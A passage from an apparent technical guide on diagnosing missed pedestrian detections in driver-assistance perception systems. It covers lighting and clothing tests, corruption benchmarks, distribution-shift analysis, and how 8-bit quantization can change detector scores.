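An edited image can easily omit the part of a lighting change that impairs detection. Suppose an engineer simulates a quarter of the exposure by dividing every pixel value by four. A background of 10,000 electrons with a noise of 100 becomes 2,500 with a noise of 25, but a camera that collected 2,500 electrons would have a noise of about 50. The pedestrian's CNR therefore stays at 12 in the edited image, when it should have fallen to 6. If the detector still finds her, the engineer may wrongly rule out exposure as the cause.

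Brightening has the opposite problem. Multiplying the dark scene by four leaves the CNR at 1.1, although an exposure four times as long would have raised it to 2.3, so the engineer may conclude that a longer exposure wouldn't have helped. Adding the missing noise makes a darkened image more realistic, but brightening has no equally simple correction.

Detectors seem much more sensitive to noise than to low contrast. Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025), in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, degraded a standard set of everyday photographs and ran five sizes of the YOLO12 detector on them. At FP32, their medium noise setting reduced mAP by between 27% and 59%, with the smallest network losing the most. Medium blur reduced it by 12% to 13%, and lower contrast typically by less than 2%. Noise hurt most of the INT8 versions even more, which matters when noise and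 quantization occur together. The noise was heavy, and would give a CNR of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 per pixel for a target 12% brighter than mid-grey. An engineer who lowers the contrast without adding noise may therefore be testing the change that a detector tolerates best.

Edits can also exaggerate the effect of lighting. Suppose an engineer suspects that low sun caused a failure, paints a white disc with a halo onto the good dusk frame, and sees the pedestrian's score fall from 0.38 to 0.15. The real lens might have produced a fainter halo, or the painted one might have covered her head. The detector may also have reacted to the disc's unnatural edge.

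A re-enactment at the same sun angle can show how much of that drop real glare would cause. Engineers film a dummy through the same type of windscreen, first without and then with a small card that shades the lens while the sun still lights the scene. If the average score is 0.37 without the card and 0.41 with it, glare lowers the score by about 0.04 in this scene, and the 0.23 drop from the painted disc overstated the effect nearly sixfold. A drop of 0.04 could still have been enough to miss a pedestrian with a margin of 0.03. Repeating the test with the uncleaned windscreen from the incident would show how much the dirt added.

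### Flashing emergency lights

Teslas using the Autopilot driver-assistance system have crashed into parked emergency vehicles in 16 documented incidents. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the flashing lights could have made the vehicles harder to detect. They used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a white car with its roof lights off for 15 seconds and then on for 15 seconds, and ran four publicly available detectors on the frames. The car's confidence scores stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but fluctuated with them on, at times falling below 0.4 in three of the detectors. One detector that had given the car a score of 0.98 gave it 0.03 in one frame.

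The timing is the best evidence that the lights were responsible. In footage from another camera, the scores rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, and a light sensor pointed at the lamps measured the same rate. An investigator could look for a match like this in a car's logged scores if the log covers at least a few flashes.

Feldman and colleagues then used a phone camera to vary one factor at a time. One detector's lowest score fell from 0.95 in full daylight to 0.59 in darkness. Slower shutter speeds made the scores less stable, but higher ISO settings, which increase the gain, made them more stable. Both changes normally brighten a picture, so brightening the frames alone could not have reproduced both results. The camera's frame rate and the colour of the lights made no clear difference.

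The average score was highest at 10 metres and lower at both 3 and 30 metres, a pattern that a test at only two distances might have missed. Close up, the lights saturated much of the picture, and from far away they hid the car.

The team also tried four programs that remove flare from photographs. These programs improve standard measures of picture quality, but all four lowered one detector's average score, from 0.63 to between 0.44 and 0.59. Making an image look better to people may therefore make detection worse.

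These results don't explain the Tesla crashes. Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detector or the crash footage, and say their findings may not carry over. They also report that three trackers failed to compensate for the lost detections, but their graphs show confidence scores, and a tracker can keep an object on its list while its latest score is low. At 1.3 flashes a second, a cycle lasts about 0.77 seconds, so a dip lasting half a cycle would end before the tracker in the invented dusk case deleted a track.

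### Reflective clothing at night

Clothing that makes a pedestrian more visible to drivers should not make a car less likely to brake. Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested this in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers. Three 2023 SUVs approached a moving dummy at 40 km/h (25 mph) in the dark. The dummy wore black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. The crosswalk was either unlit or lit to 10 lux or the federally recommended 20 lux. Including two extra conditions for high beams, the study covered 26 conditions in 167 runs.

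The table shows the average speed reduction with low beams for two of the cars, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025).

| Car | Lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
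| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither car slowed for the dummy with reflective strips, even under lighting in which both slowed for the dummy in plain black clothing. The third car, a Subaru Forester, avoided the dummy in every run but one, so the strips don't make a pedestrian undetectable in general.

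The effect of lighting depended on the dummy's clothing. An engineer who swept the lighting with the dummy in black would conclude that 20 lux helps the Mazda a lot, but the same sweep with the dummy in white would show no benefit. A sweep result therefore holds only for the other scene settings used, and the report should list them.

Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have broken up the human outline that the software expects, but they could not check this without access to the detectors' scores. They ran each condition at most three times and did no significance tests. They also left open whether strips would cause the same problem on the fluorescent clothing that road workers normally wear.

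For *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), the US motoring organisation AAA drove four cars from model years 2024 and 2025 at a dummy in ordinary or high-visibility clothing, with five runs per car in each condition. At night, the Honda Accord responded in three of five runs with ordinary clothing and avoided the dummy in two. With high-visibility clothing, it gave no warning and didn't brake in any run. Two cars did better with high-visibility clothing: the Chevrolet Malibu avoided the dummy in three runs instead of one, and the Tesla Model 3 in five instead of four. The Toyota Camry always stopped in time. In daylight, the Accord avoided the dummy in all ten runs.

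Five runs per condition leave a lot of room for chance. Even if clothing made no difference to the Accord, its three night-time responses would all fall among the ordinary-clothing runs one time in twelve. Identical runs can also vary widely. With ordinary clothing at night, the Malibu avoided the dummy once and hit it at 11, 21, 35 and 39 km/h in the other four runs, so the result of a single test would have depended largely on chance.

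Braking is also an indirect measure of perception. In AAA's daytime runs with ordinary clothing, the Tesla warned the driver all five times but never applied automatic braking, and it hit the dummy twice. The warnings suggest that the car had detected the dummy, so treating the lack of braking as a missed detection would probably misdiagnose the failure.

### What corruption benchmarks can predict

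Track tests are slow, so researchers mostly measure robustness by corrupting existing images with software. Later benchmarks followed the example of ImageNet-C (2019), which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to a large set of photographs. KITTI-C applies 27 corruptions to camera images and lidar points from driving data, at five levels of severity, according to *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025). *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists similar benchmarks built on other driving datasets, including Robo3D, which also covers sensor failures.

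Lidar tests need their own corruptions because bad weather affects lidar differently than it affects cameras. Fog, rain and snow weaken the laser pulses, reflect some of the light back as clutter, and leave fewer points on real objects (*Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment*, 2026).

The main advantage of synthetic corruption is that engineers can compare the same scene with and without it. Real recordings in snow may also differ from recordings in clear weather in streets, traffic and distances to other cars. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) aims to separate the effects of weather on lidar detection from these confounding factors.

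Some artificial corruptions predict performance in real weather better than others. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared the accuracy of networks trained on the same street scenes on artificially corrupted images and on real images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The networks did segmentation (labelling every pixel), so the figures may differ for detectors. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of accuracies rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean they had no linear relationship.

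| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall figure that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for relative comparisons. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) repeats the claim and adds that researchers needn't capture such images in the wild. The individual results don't support so strong a claim. Artificial frost predicted accuracy in real fog better than artificial fog did, and the brightness corruption explained only about 7% of the variation in accuracy at night (0.270 squared). The standard brightness corruption makes pictures brighter, so it doesn't closely imitate darkness.

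Even a high correlation wouldn't be enough to diagnose a particular miss. Networks that do well on artificial snow would also tend to do well in real snow, which is useful for choosing between them, but a given network could still miss different objects in each, or miss them for different reasons.

Severity settings are also hard to relate to the weather on the day. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) draws rain on camera images at densities of 0.01, 0.10 and 0.20, which an investigator can't match to a rainfall record. Its lidar fog settings of 0.005, 0.02 and 0.06 are easier to interpret. If they measure how much light is lost per metre, as in the usual fog model, they correspond to visibilities of about 600, 150 and 50 metres.

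*CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, matches its artificial rain and snow to real weather images on two measured properties each. It cautions that this checks only the appearance of the artificial weather, not whether the robustness rankings carry over to real weather. It also keeps corruptions that affect the networks similarly, because similar drops in performance can have different causes and call for different remedies.

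Studies of lidar training suggest that simulated weather doesn't fully reproduce the effects of real weather. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) found that simulated snow improved a detector's performance in real snow, but that adding some real snow scans to clear-weather training data produced a large improvement for every class of object. In *WILD SAM* (2026), training methods that used real bad-weather data consistently beat one that used only simulation. These gains also suggest that a detector may fail in snow because its training data contained too little snow, but a sweep can't establish whether that is the cause.

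Most of these benchmarks treat each image separately, but a car acts on a sequence of them. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) argues that such offline tests miss effects that build up as the car drives, and applies its own disturbances to datasets, to the car's hardware in the laboratory, and to a car on the road. Testing images separately can overstate or understate the danger. A tracker may keep following a pedestrian through a few frames in which the detector misses her, so a benchmark that counts every missed frame will overstate the danger. But a smear on the lens can hide her for several seconds, which a benchmark that draws new random noise on every frame won't reproduce.

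## Testing for distribution shift

Engineers test for distribution shift by comparing the data they developed the network on with the data that the fleet (all the cars running that software) receives in use. They do this to find out, for example, whether the training data contained enough pedestrians in low light, or whether the cars now drive at night more often than their developers expected. A lighting sweep can show that a pedestrian's score falls as the exposure gets shorter, but it can't show either of these things.

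### Three kinds of shift

Let x be an input, such as an image, and y the right answer for it, such as "pedestrian, 17 metres ahead". P(x) describes how often each input occurs, P(y) how often each answer is right, and P(y|x) how likely each answer is to be right for a given input. The probability of an input and an answer occurring together factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

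In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the distribution of labels for a given input, P(y|x), doesn't. This happens when cars whose perception models were trained mostly on daytime images start driving at night. An update to the image-processing software that sharpens every picture has a similar effect. In both cases, the correct label for a pedestrian is the same, but the pixels differ from those in the training data.

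In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) doesn't, so pedestrians look the same as before but there are more or fewer of them. Suppose a detector finds 95% of pedestrians and wrongly reports 0.5% of other objects as pedestrians. If 2,000 of 10,000 objects in a city centre are pedestrians, its precision is 97.9%. If only 50 of 10,000 objects on a motorway are pedestrians, its precision falls to about 49%, although its recall is still 95%. Label shift doesn't directly cause misses, but the detector will miss more pedestrians if a team raises the score threshold to remove the false alarms.

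In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same input has a different right answer. Moving a camera can cause this. On a flat road, a pedestrian whose feet appear at an angle θ below the horizon is h / tan θ away from a camera mounted at height h. At 5 degrees, the distance is 17.1 metres for a camera 1.5 metres above the road and 11.4 metres for one at 1.0 metre. A network that learned distances from the higher camera may overestimate this distance by almost 6 metres when it uses the lower one.

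A new camera often brings several of these changes at once, since it may render colours differently as well as sit lower.

### What one incident can show

A distribution describes a population of scenes, so nobody can tell from one frame whether the distribution has shifted. An investigator therefore cannot test whether distribution shift caused a miss by examining that incident alone, but can check whether similar scenes were rare in the development data and whether the network does worse on them.

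Testing for distribution shift requires knowing both how common similar scenes were in training and the detector's recall on them. A pedestrian leading a camel may be unique in the data and still be easy to detect, in which case her rarity doesn't explain a miss. If similar scenes were common in training but recall on them is low, the network has a weakness that its developers could have measured before release, and this explains the miss without any shift. If the scenes were common and recall on them is normal, the miss may be one of the few per cent that occur in all kinds of scenes, and a thin margin is a more promising explanation to investigate.

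NHTSA asked Tesla how many of its training examples contain fog, glare and dust. Those counts can show only whether the conditions are rare in the training data. Ten thousand foggy examples don't guarantee good recall in fog.

### Searching the training data for similar scenes

The network converts each part of an image into a feature vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Objects that the network treats as similar tend to have vectors close together, so engineers can look up the nearest neighbours of the missed pedestrian's vector.

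Engineers compute the vector for a crop around the pedestrian, because the nearest neighbours of a whole frame may match only its street. They then measure the distance from this vector to that of every labelled pedestrian in the training data and record the tenth-smallest, counting only the closest match from each drive. Otherwise, ten nearly identical frames of one person would count as ten independent examples.

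To interpret the distance, engineers compare it with the same measurement for a few thousand pedestrians whom the developers held out of training. If the missed pedestrian's distance is 0.42 and only 3% of the held-out pedestrians have a larger one (invented numbers), she is unusual by this measure. The engineers should also look at her ten neighbours, because the distance doesn't show whether they resemble her in coat, pose or the wall behind her.

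Feature distance can be badly misleading when it is computed with the network that failed. If that network can't distinguish a dark coat from a hedge, the feature vector of a pedestrian in a dark coat may lie among those of thousands of hedges, so the training data seems to cover her well. Measuring the distance with a second, independently trained network gives a useful comparison. A large distance can be just as misleading, since a sticker on the windscreen may change the vector without affecting detection.

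*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives an example in which accuracy fell even though the network's features looked similar on old and new data. The networks classified land use in satellite images, and were trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. One was trained with DANN, a method that makes the features of old and new images hard to tell apart. DANN largely succeeded at this, but the relation between the features and the right answer had changed, and accuracy still fell by about 7 points, much as it did with ordinary training.

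For detectors that combine sensors, *Understanding Cross-Sensor Feature Variations for Generalizable 3D Perception* (2026) argues that differences between datasets pass through encoding, projection and fusion, so checking only the input or only the final features is not enough. An engineer can measure the distance after each of these steps to see where it grows.

### Telling fleet data from training data

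A nearest-neighbour search covers only one scene. To compare whole populations, engineers can run a two-sample test by training a classifier to distinguish fleet images from training data, then testing it on held-out drives. If the two sources don't differ, the classifier should score about 50% on equal numbers of images from each.

With 1,000 independent test images, the accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so 54% would be modest evidence of a difference. If the 1,000 images come from only 20 drives, 54% would be almost no evidence. As a control, the team can run the same test on two groups of drives from the development data, which should be hard to tell apart.

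High classifier accuracy proves only that the images differ. The classifier might reach 99% by using a faint tint that doesn't affect the detector, so the team should look at the images the classifier labels most confidently and then check whether the detector's recall differs on them.

If the cars saved raw sensor data, engineers can test a new image-processing version more directly. They process the same recordings with the old and new versions, run the same network on both results, and count the pedestrians it finds with only one version. Suppose it finds 50 of 2,000 pedestrians only with the old version and 20 only with the new one (invented numbers). If the version made no difference, these 70 should divide about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. Because the streets and pedestrians are identical in both runs, the processing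 must have caused the difference.

### Measuring recall on slices

Engineers define a slice of the data containing scenes like the incident and measure recall on it to find out whether the network does worse there. Another team must be able to apply the same definition. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) defines slices for pedestrian detection by measurable signals: mean brightness and the share of dark pixels for night, the height of the person's box for small or distant pedestrians, the overlap of person and vehicle boxes for occlusion, and a sharpness score for motion blur.

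Such signals are proxies, so a low mean brightness could come from a tunnel or a short exposure rather than from night. Hüger's prototype identifies dense crowds by the number of detected persons. If the detections come from the network under investigation, the prototype will overlook crowds in which the network misses most people. Human labels avoid this problem.

Each recall figure needs an interval. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals, which remain sensible for small samples, for an invented test.

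| Slice | Pedestrians found | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 4,850 of 5,000 | 97% | 96.5% to 97.4% |
| Night | 180 of 200 | 90% | 85.1% to 93.4% |
| Night, rain and dark clothing | 16 of 20 | 80% | 58.4% to 91.9% |

Recall is clearly lower at night than by day. The smallest slice most resembles the incident and has the lowest recall, but its interval includes 90%, so the team can't conclude that rain and dark clothing reduce recall more than night alone does. It needs more examples before attributing the failure to dark clothing.

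These intervals assume independent pedestrians. If one person appears in 30 frames, the team should count her once, or resample whole drives to estimate the uncertainty. It should also exclude the incident from the slice it belongs to, because that scene was selected for being a miss. The team should test the inference engine saved from the car, since quantization may have made the network less robust than the version the developers evaluated.

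### Slices that software finds

Engineers may not know which conditions to slice by. Slice discovery tools look for them automatically, usually by clustering images that have similar features and many errors. A person then looks at a cluster and describes it, for example as "stop signs in snow".

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people's descriptions of where a model fails are correct. They ran two tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, on a network that recognised objects in everyday photographs. Fifteen computer science students each described 12 groups of images, some produced by the tools and others sampled at random from the network's errors. The researchers then collected new images matching each description and counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on them was at least 20 points below its average for that object.

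Of the 136 checkable descriptions, 73% of those for Domino's groups were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for the groups of random errors. Only Domino's advantage over the random errors was statistically significant. Three students saw each group, and all three described the same thing for only a quarter of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot.

Students' descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images in a group were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for the two tools overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the tools select the errors and leave out similar images that the model got right. Suppose a detector finds 950 of 1,000 stop signs in snow, and a tool puts 20 of the 50 misses in one group. Someone who saw only that group would conclude that the detector fails in snow, although its recall there is 95%.

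This makes claims of more coherent slices hard to interpret. *HiBug2* (2025), a newer tool, reports better coherence and coverage on several tasks, including object detection, and better model repair. The coherence figures alone don't show that a given slice is a real weakness.

The remedy is to treat the description as a hypothesis and collect the whole slice, meaning every image that fits the description, including those the model handled correctly. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents a tool that tries to find every example that fits a stated criterion. *GH-ESD* (2025) also checks whether errors become more likely as images fit the description more strongly. For example, if heavy snow causes misses, light snow should usually cause fewer. One version of its test keeps a slice only if the rank correlation between fit and error is at least 0.5 and statistically significant.

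Even these checks produce false positives when a team tests many slices. If it tests 50 harmless slices at the 5% level, it should expect two or three to fail by chance. The slices that fail need a second test on fresh data.

### Dividing up a drop in recall

Suppose a detector has a recall of 97% by day and 90% at night, and 10% of the pedestrians in the development data appear at night. Its overall recall is

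0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 90% = 96.3%

In the fleet, 40% of pedestrians appear at night. If the detector did as well as before in each slice, its recall would be

0.6 × 97% + 0.4 × 90% = 94.2%

The fleet's measured recall is 92.0%. The changed mix accounts for 2.1 points of the 4.3-point drop, and worse performance within the slices accounts for the other 2.2. These numbers are invented, but the calculation works for any set of slices that covers the data without overlapping.

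How much of the drop in recall is attributed to performance and how much to the mix depends on which the engineer updates first in the calculation. Suppose the fleet's recall is 96% by day and 86% at night, which gives the 92.0% above. If the engineer updates performance first and keeps the old mix, recall falls 1.3 points, from 96.3% to 95.0%. Updating the mix then lowers recall by another 3.0 points. Two published methods handle this ambiguity differently.

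**A shared population.** Cai and colleagues compare performance on inputs that are common in both populations. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of an input in the development and fleet data, they define a shared distribution S with frequencies proportional to

p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

In the example, S is 81.8% day and 18.2% night. The method then moves from the development data to the fleet in three steps:

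1. Keep the old performance and change the mix from the development data's to S. Recall falls by 0.6 points. A large drop here means that the fleet has more of the hard scenes that were already in the development data.
2. Keep the mix at S and change to the fleet's performance. Recall falls by 1.5 points. A large drop here means that the network does worse on inputs with the same description.
3. Keep the fleet's performance and change the mix from S to the fleet's. Recall falls by 2.2 points. A large drop here points to scenes that were rare or absent in development.

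For images, p(x) and q(x) can't be calculated directly, so Cai and colleagues estimate them with a classifier like the one in the two-sample test. With equal amounts of data from each source, a development example's weight is the classifier's probability that it came from the fleet, and a fleet example's weight is the probability that it came from the development data. An example therefore gets more weight when the classifier assigns a lower probability to its true source.

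The method needs labelled fleet data and inputs that occur in both populations. If a new camera tints every image, the classifier can separate the two sets perfectly, leaving no shared population to compare. In that case, the engineer can describe scenes more coarsely, for example by time of day and distance. The performance measure also has to be an average over examples. Recall is such an average if each real pedestrian is one example, but mAP is not.

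A large drop in the second step doesn't prove concept shift. In one of the researchers' tests, a model that predicted employment from census data was right 70% of the time in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, and the method attributed most of the loss to the second step. They had deliberately left out education, which differed between the states. Adding it raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. Similarly, if the fleet's nights are wetter and nobody recorded rain, the effect of rain will look like worse performance at night.

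*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a total among several contributors. The method averages each factor's effect over every possible order in which the factors can change from their old distributions to their new ones. With two factors, this is the average over the two orders above.

| Method | Changed mix | Worse performance within slices |
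|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first | 2.10 points | 2.20 points |
| Change the performance first | 3.00 points | 1.30 points |
| Shared population | 2.75 points | 1.55 points |
| Shapley value | 2.55 points | 1.75 points |

Every row adds up to 4.3 and comes from the same data, so a report should state which rule it used. The safe conclusion is that both factors contributed.

Zhang and colleagues' method can handle more factors, such as weather, traffic and camera version, than Cai and colleagues' method, but it makes stronger assumptions. The engineer must observe every relevant variable and know the causal graph, which shows which variables influence which others. The factors must be able to change independently, and anything that occurs in the new data must also have been possible in the old data.

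The choice of causal graph affects what an increase in error is attributed to. Zhang and colleagues describe two cases with the same increase. In the first, a change in the inputs causes the labels to change, so the increase is due entirely to the inputs. In the second, a change in the labels causes the inputs to change, so the increase is due entirely to the labels. Observational data generally can't show which case applies.

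Neither paper tests its method on an object detector. Zhang and colleagues' most practical test used a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained it on data from hospitals in the US Midwest and applied it to hospitals in the South. Their method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to patients' ages, though they had partly created the age difference between the two groups themselves. Adding older patients to the training data shrank the increase by 36.6%. Changing the suspected cause in this way gives stronger evidence than the attribution alone.

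### Other cities, weather and cameras

Driving datasets can hide distribution shift if the same conditions appear in training and testing. nuScenes, a widely used public dataset, contains drives from Boston and Singapore, and its standard split includes both cities in the training and test sets. *CityGen* (2026) therefore proposes a benchmark in which models are trained on all the Singapore scenes and tested on all the Boston ones.

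Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CCF*, trained a camera-lidar detector on 226 clear daytime scenes from Singapore. It reached an mAP of 68.2% on scenes of the same kind. The table shows its mAP on other kinds of scenes, and the mAP of the same design trained on the full nuScenes training set.

| Test scenes | Trained on clear days in Singapore | Trained on the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 44.7% | 72.9% |
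| Night | 44.2% | 46.9% |
| Boston | 50.6% | 73.6% |

The full set contains far more scenes, and more varied ones, so variety alone may not account for the recovery in rain and Boston. But the recovery does rule out the explanation that those scenes are too hard for this design.

Much of the weakness in the night row may come from the scoring, though it looks like a problem that more data can't fix. The night scenes contain no buses, trailers or construction vehicles, but the mAP still averages over all ten classes. If each missing class counts as zero, the highest possible score is 70%. Averaged over the seven classes present, the night results would be about 63% and 67%, close to the 68.2% for clear days. This is label shift distorting a summary score, and anyone who read only the average would attribute the low score to darkness.

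Wu and colleagues also tested the camera branch of an earlier version of the system. Its boxes in the image stayed good in every condition, but its average error in estimating distance grew from 1.78 metres on clear days in Singapore to 2.55 metres in Boston and 3.01 metres in rain. An investigator who checked only the boxes in the image might miss that the camera branch had put the object in the wrong place.

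Moving to another city can affect driving more than perception scores suggest. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports results for SparseDrive, an end-to-end model trained only on Boston and tested in three districts of Singapore. Its average path error rose from 0.61 metres in Boston to 1.06 in One-North and 1.08 in Queenstown. Its collision rate rose from 0.01% in Boston to 0.45% in One-North and 0.10% in Queenstown, so the two districts had very different collision rates despite similar path errors. Harder streets in Singapore may explain some of the gap with Boston, and part of it probably concerns planning, since traffic in Singapore drives on the left.

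Simulation can separate the effect of something unfamiliar on the road from the effects of location and traffic. *Fail2Drive* (2026) pairs each simulated route containing something unfamiliar with a route that lacks it but has the same location and an equivalent traffic situation. The difference in driving performance between the two routes isolates the effect of the unfamiliar element.

Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, used the same idea for camera positions. They simulated every scene with two sets of six cameras. One set was placed as in an SUV and the other as in a subcompact car, 50 centimetres lower and closer together. The traffic, weather and lenses were identical. They trained six detectors on one set and tested them on the other.

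Detectors tested on cameras other than those they were trained on scored an average of 19.6 mAP points lower than detectors trained and tested on the same cameras. The average loss was about 7 points for the two versions of BEVFormer, which gathers image features into a fixed grid around the car, and 37 for StreamPETR, which has no such grid. The average position error grew by 0.34 metres for detectors moved from the SUV to the subcompact. An investigator should therefore ask which vehicle supplied the training data before assuming that a detector with a good record on one vehicle model will work on another.

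Even with matching training data, the detectors scored 3.4 points lower on the subcompact than on the SUV, because other cars block more of the view from a lower camera. Comparing the two cars' scores would wrongly attribute this part of the difference to distribution shift from unfamiliar cameras.

*Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025) notes that lidar detectors, too, often do much worse with a sensor arrangement other than the one they were optimised for. It adds that research on adapting detectors has largely overlooked this and focused on changes in place and weather.

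### When the data looked ordinary

Training data can be badly labelled even when tests find no unusual inputs. In an invented case, a car fails to list a pedestrian who is pushing a bicycle. The training data contains 400 similar people from 90 drives. The missed pedestrian's feature distance is typical, and a classifier can't distinguish fleet images from training images. These results suggest that there is no distribution shift, but an engineer then checks the labels of the 400 similar people and finds that 312 of them share a single box marked "bicycle" with the bicycle they are pushing.

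The labelling guide had required annotators to treat the pair as one object. A later guide, which the investigators used, requires a separate pedestrian box. The detector's recall on this slice is 95% against the old labels but 31% against the new ones, because it learned the old labelling rule. P(x) is the same in both sets, but P(y|x) has changed, so tests that use only the images do not detect the shift.

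Other labelling rules can do similar damage. If annotators skip pedestrians less than 40 pixels tall, and training treats everything without a label as background, the network learns to give distant pedestrians low scores.

The method of Cai and colleagues could show the bicycle problem as a drop in its second step, but only if someone labels the fleet data under the new guide. If annotators use the old guide for both sets, recall looks fine in both and there is no drop to break down. The team can check for this by having two people label a hundred of the neighbours without seeing the existing labels, then comparing their labels with the ones used to train the network.

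## Testing for effects of quantization and conversion

Exporting, compiling and quantizing a network can each change its scores. To find out whether one of these steps contributed to a missed detection, engineers run the same input through successive versions of the network, from the original to the one on the car's chip, and look for the version at which the score drops.

### How 8-bit quantization works

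An 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values, so quantization replaces each number in the network with the nearest of 256 evenly spaced levels. For numbers between 0 and some maximum, the software calculates

s = max / 255

q = clamp(round(x / s), 0, 255)

Here x is the original number, s is the step between levels and q is the stored integer. The clamp turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 255 into 255. Multiplying q by s gives the value that the network effectively uses.

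The table applies this to two activations, the values that one layer passes to the next.

| Range | Step | 0.1 becomes | 9 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 0.024 | 0.094 | 6 |
| 0 to 60 | 0.24 | 0 | 8.9 |

With a range of 0 to 6, the small activation of 0.1 stays almost unchanged, but the software clips the large one to 6. If a single outlier stretches the range to 60, the large activation is no longer clipped, but the small one rounds to zero. If the small activation was the network's faint response to a pedestrian in a dark coat, the later layers no longer receive it.

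Weights can be negative, so developers often use symmetric quantization, which sets the scale s to the largest absolute value divided by 127 and stores integers from −128 to 127. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but activations that are never negative use only half of the levels. Asymmetric quantization adds an offset so that the levels cover only the range of values that occur.

The chip multiplies the integer weights by the integer activations and adds up the products as 32-bit integers. Integer addition is exact, so the order doesn't affect the sum, unlike in floating-point arithmetic. The chip then rescales each sum and rounds it to 8 bits for the next layer. If one chip rescales a sum to 24.499 and another rescales it to 24.501, they round it to 24 and 25.

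### Quantizer calibration

Developers know a network's weights in advance, but its activations depend on the input, so they calibrate the quantizer by running sample data through the network and recording the activations at each layer. The simplest rule for choosing the quantizer's range, min-max, sets it to cover every recorded value. Other rules clip rare large values to keep the quantization steps small.

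Under the min-max rule, more sample data can make the network less accurate. *Mixed Precision PointPillars for Efficient 3D Object Detection with TensorRT* (Fuengfusin, Yoneda and Suganuma, 2026) reports this effect in PointPillars, a network that detects objects in lidar data. Calibrating the quantizer with four frames gave an mAP 23.8 points higher than calibrating it with 4,096, because the larger sample was more likely to contain an extreme value that stretched the range. Using so few frames is an unreliable fix, since four frames from dry roads may not include the values that occur in rain.

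*Is INT8 Portable?* (Shin, 2026) compared two toolchains that quantized roughly the same part of DETR, a widely used image detector, and left most of the rest in floating point. The toolchain that set quantization ranges by min-max lost 36.9% of the detector's mAP, while the one that used a moving average, which dampens outliers, lost none. Shin attributes the difference to the range rule by ruling out other explanations, but did not swap the rules within one toolchain, and the two tests used different numbers of images.

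Developers also choose how many values share a range. Suppose the weights in one channel of a layer run from −2 to 2 and those in another from −0.005 to 0.005. With per-tensor quantization, the whole layer has one range and a step of 0.016, so every weight in the second channel rounds to zero. Per-channel quantization avoids this by giving each channel its own range. Developers commonly use it for weights, while a layer's activations usually share one range.

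Everything above concerns post-training quantization. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding while the network trains, so that the network learns weights that tolerate it. This raised the INT8 mAP of PointPillars from 13.1 to 58.2, compared with 64.6 in FP32. Because this training also changes the weights, comparing the resulting network with the original FP32 one doesn't isolate the effect of rounding. The closest FP32 comparison uses the retrained weights with the simulated rounding switched off.

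### The ladder test

In a ladder test, engineers run the incident frames and a control set through five versions of the network. Each version adds one stage of the process between training and deployment in the car.

| Rung | What it adds | What to check if the miss first appears here |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the training framework | Nothing | The network itself, since it misses the object without quantization |
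| Exported FP32 graph | Export to a model file | Conversion errors, built-in thresholds |
| FP16 engine | Compilation and 16-bit arithmetic | Numbers too large for FP16, merged operations, a thin margin |
| Simulated INT8 | Rounding to INT8 levels, still in floating-point arithmetic | Ranges, sensitive layers, a thin margin |
| INT8 on the car's chip | Integer arithmetic and the chip maker's software | Rounding on the chip, ignored settings |

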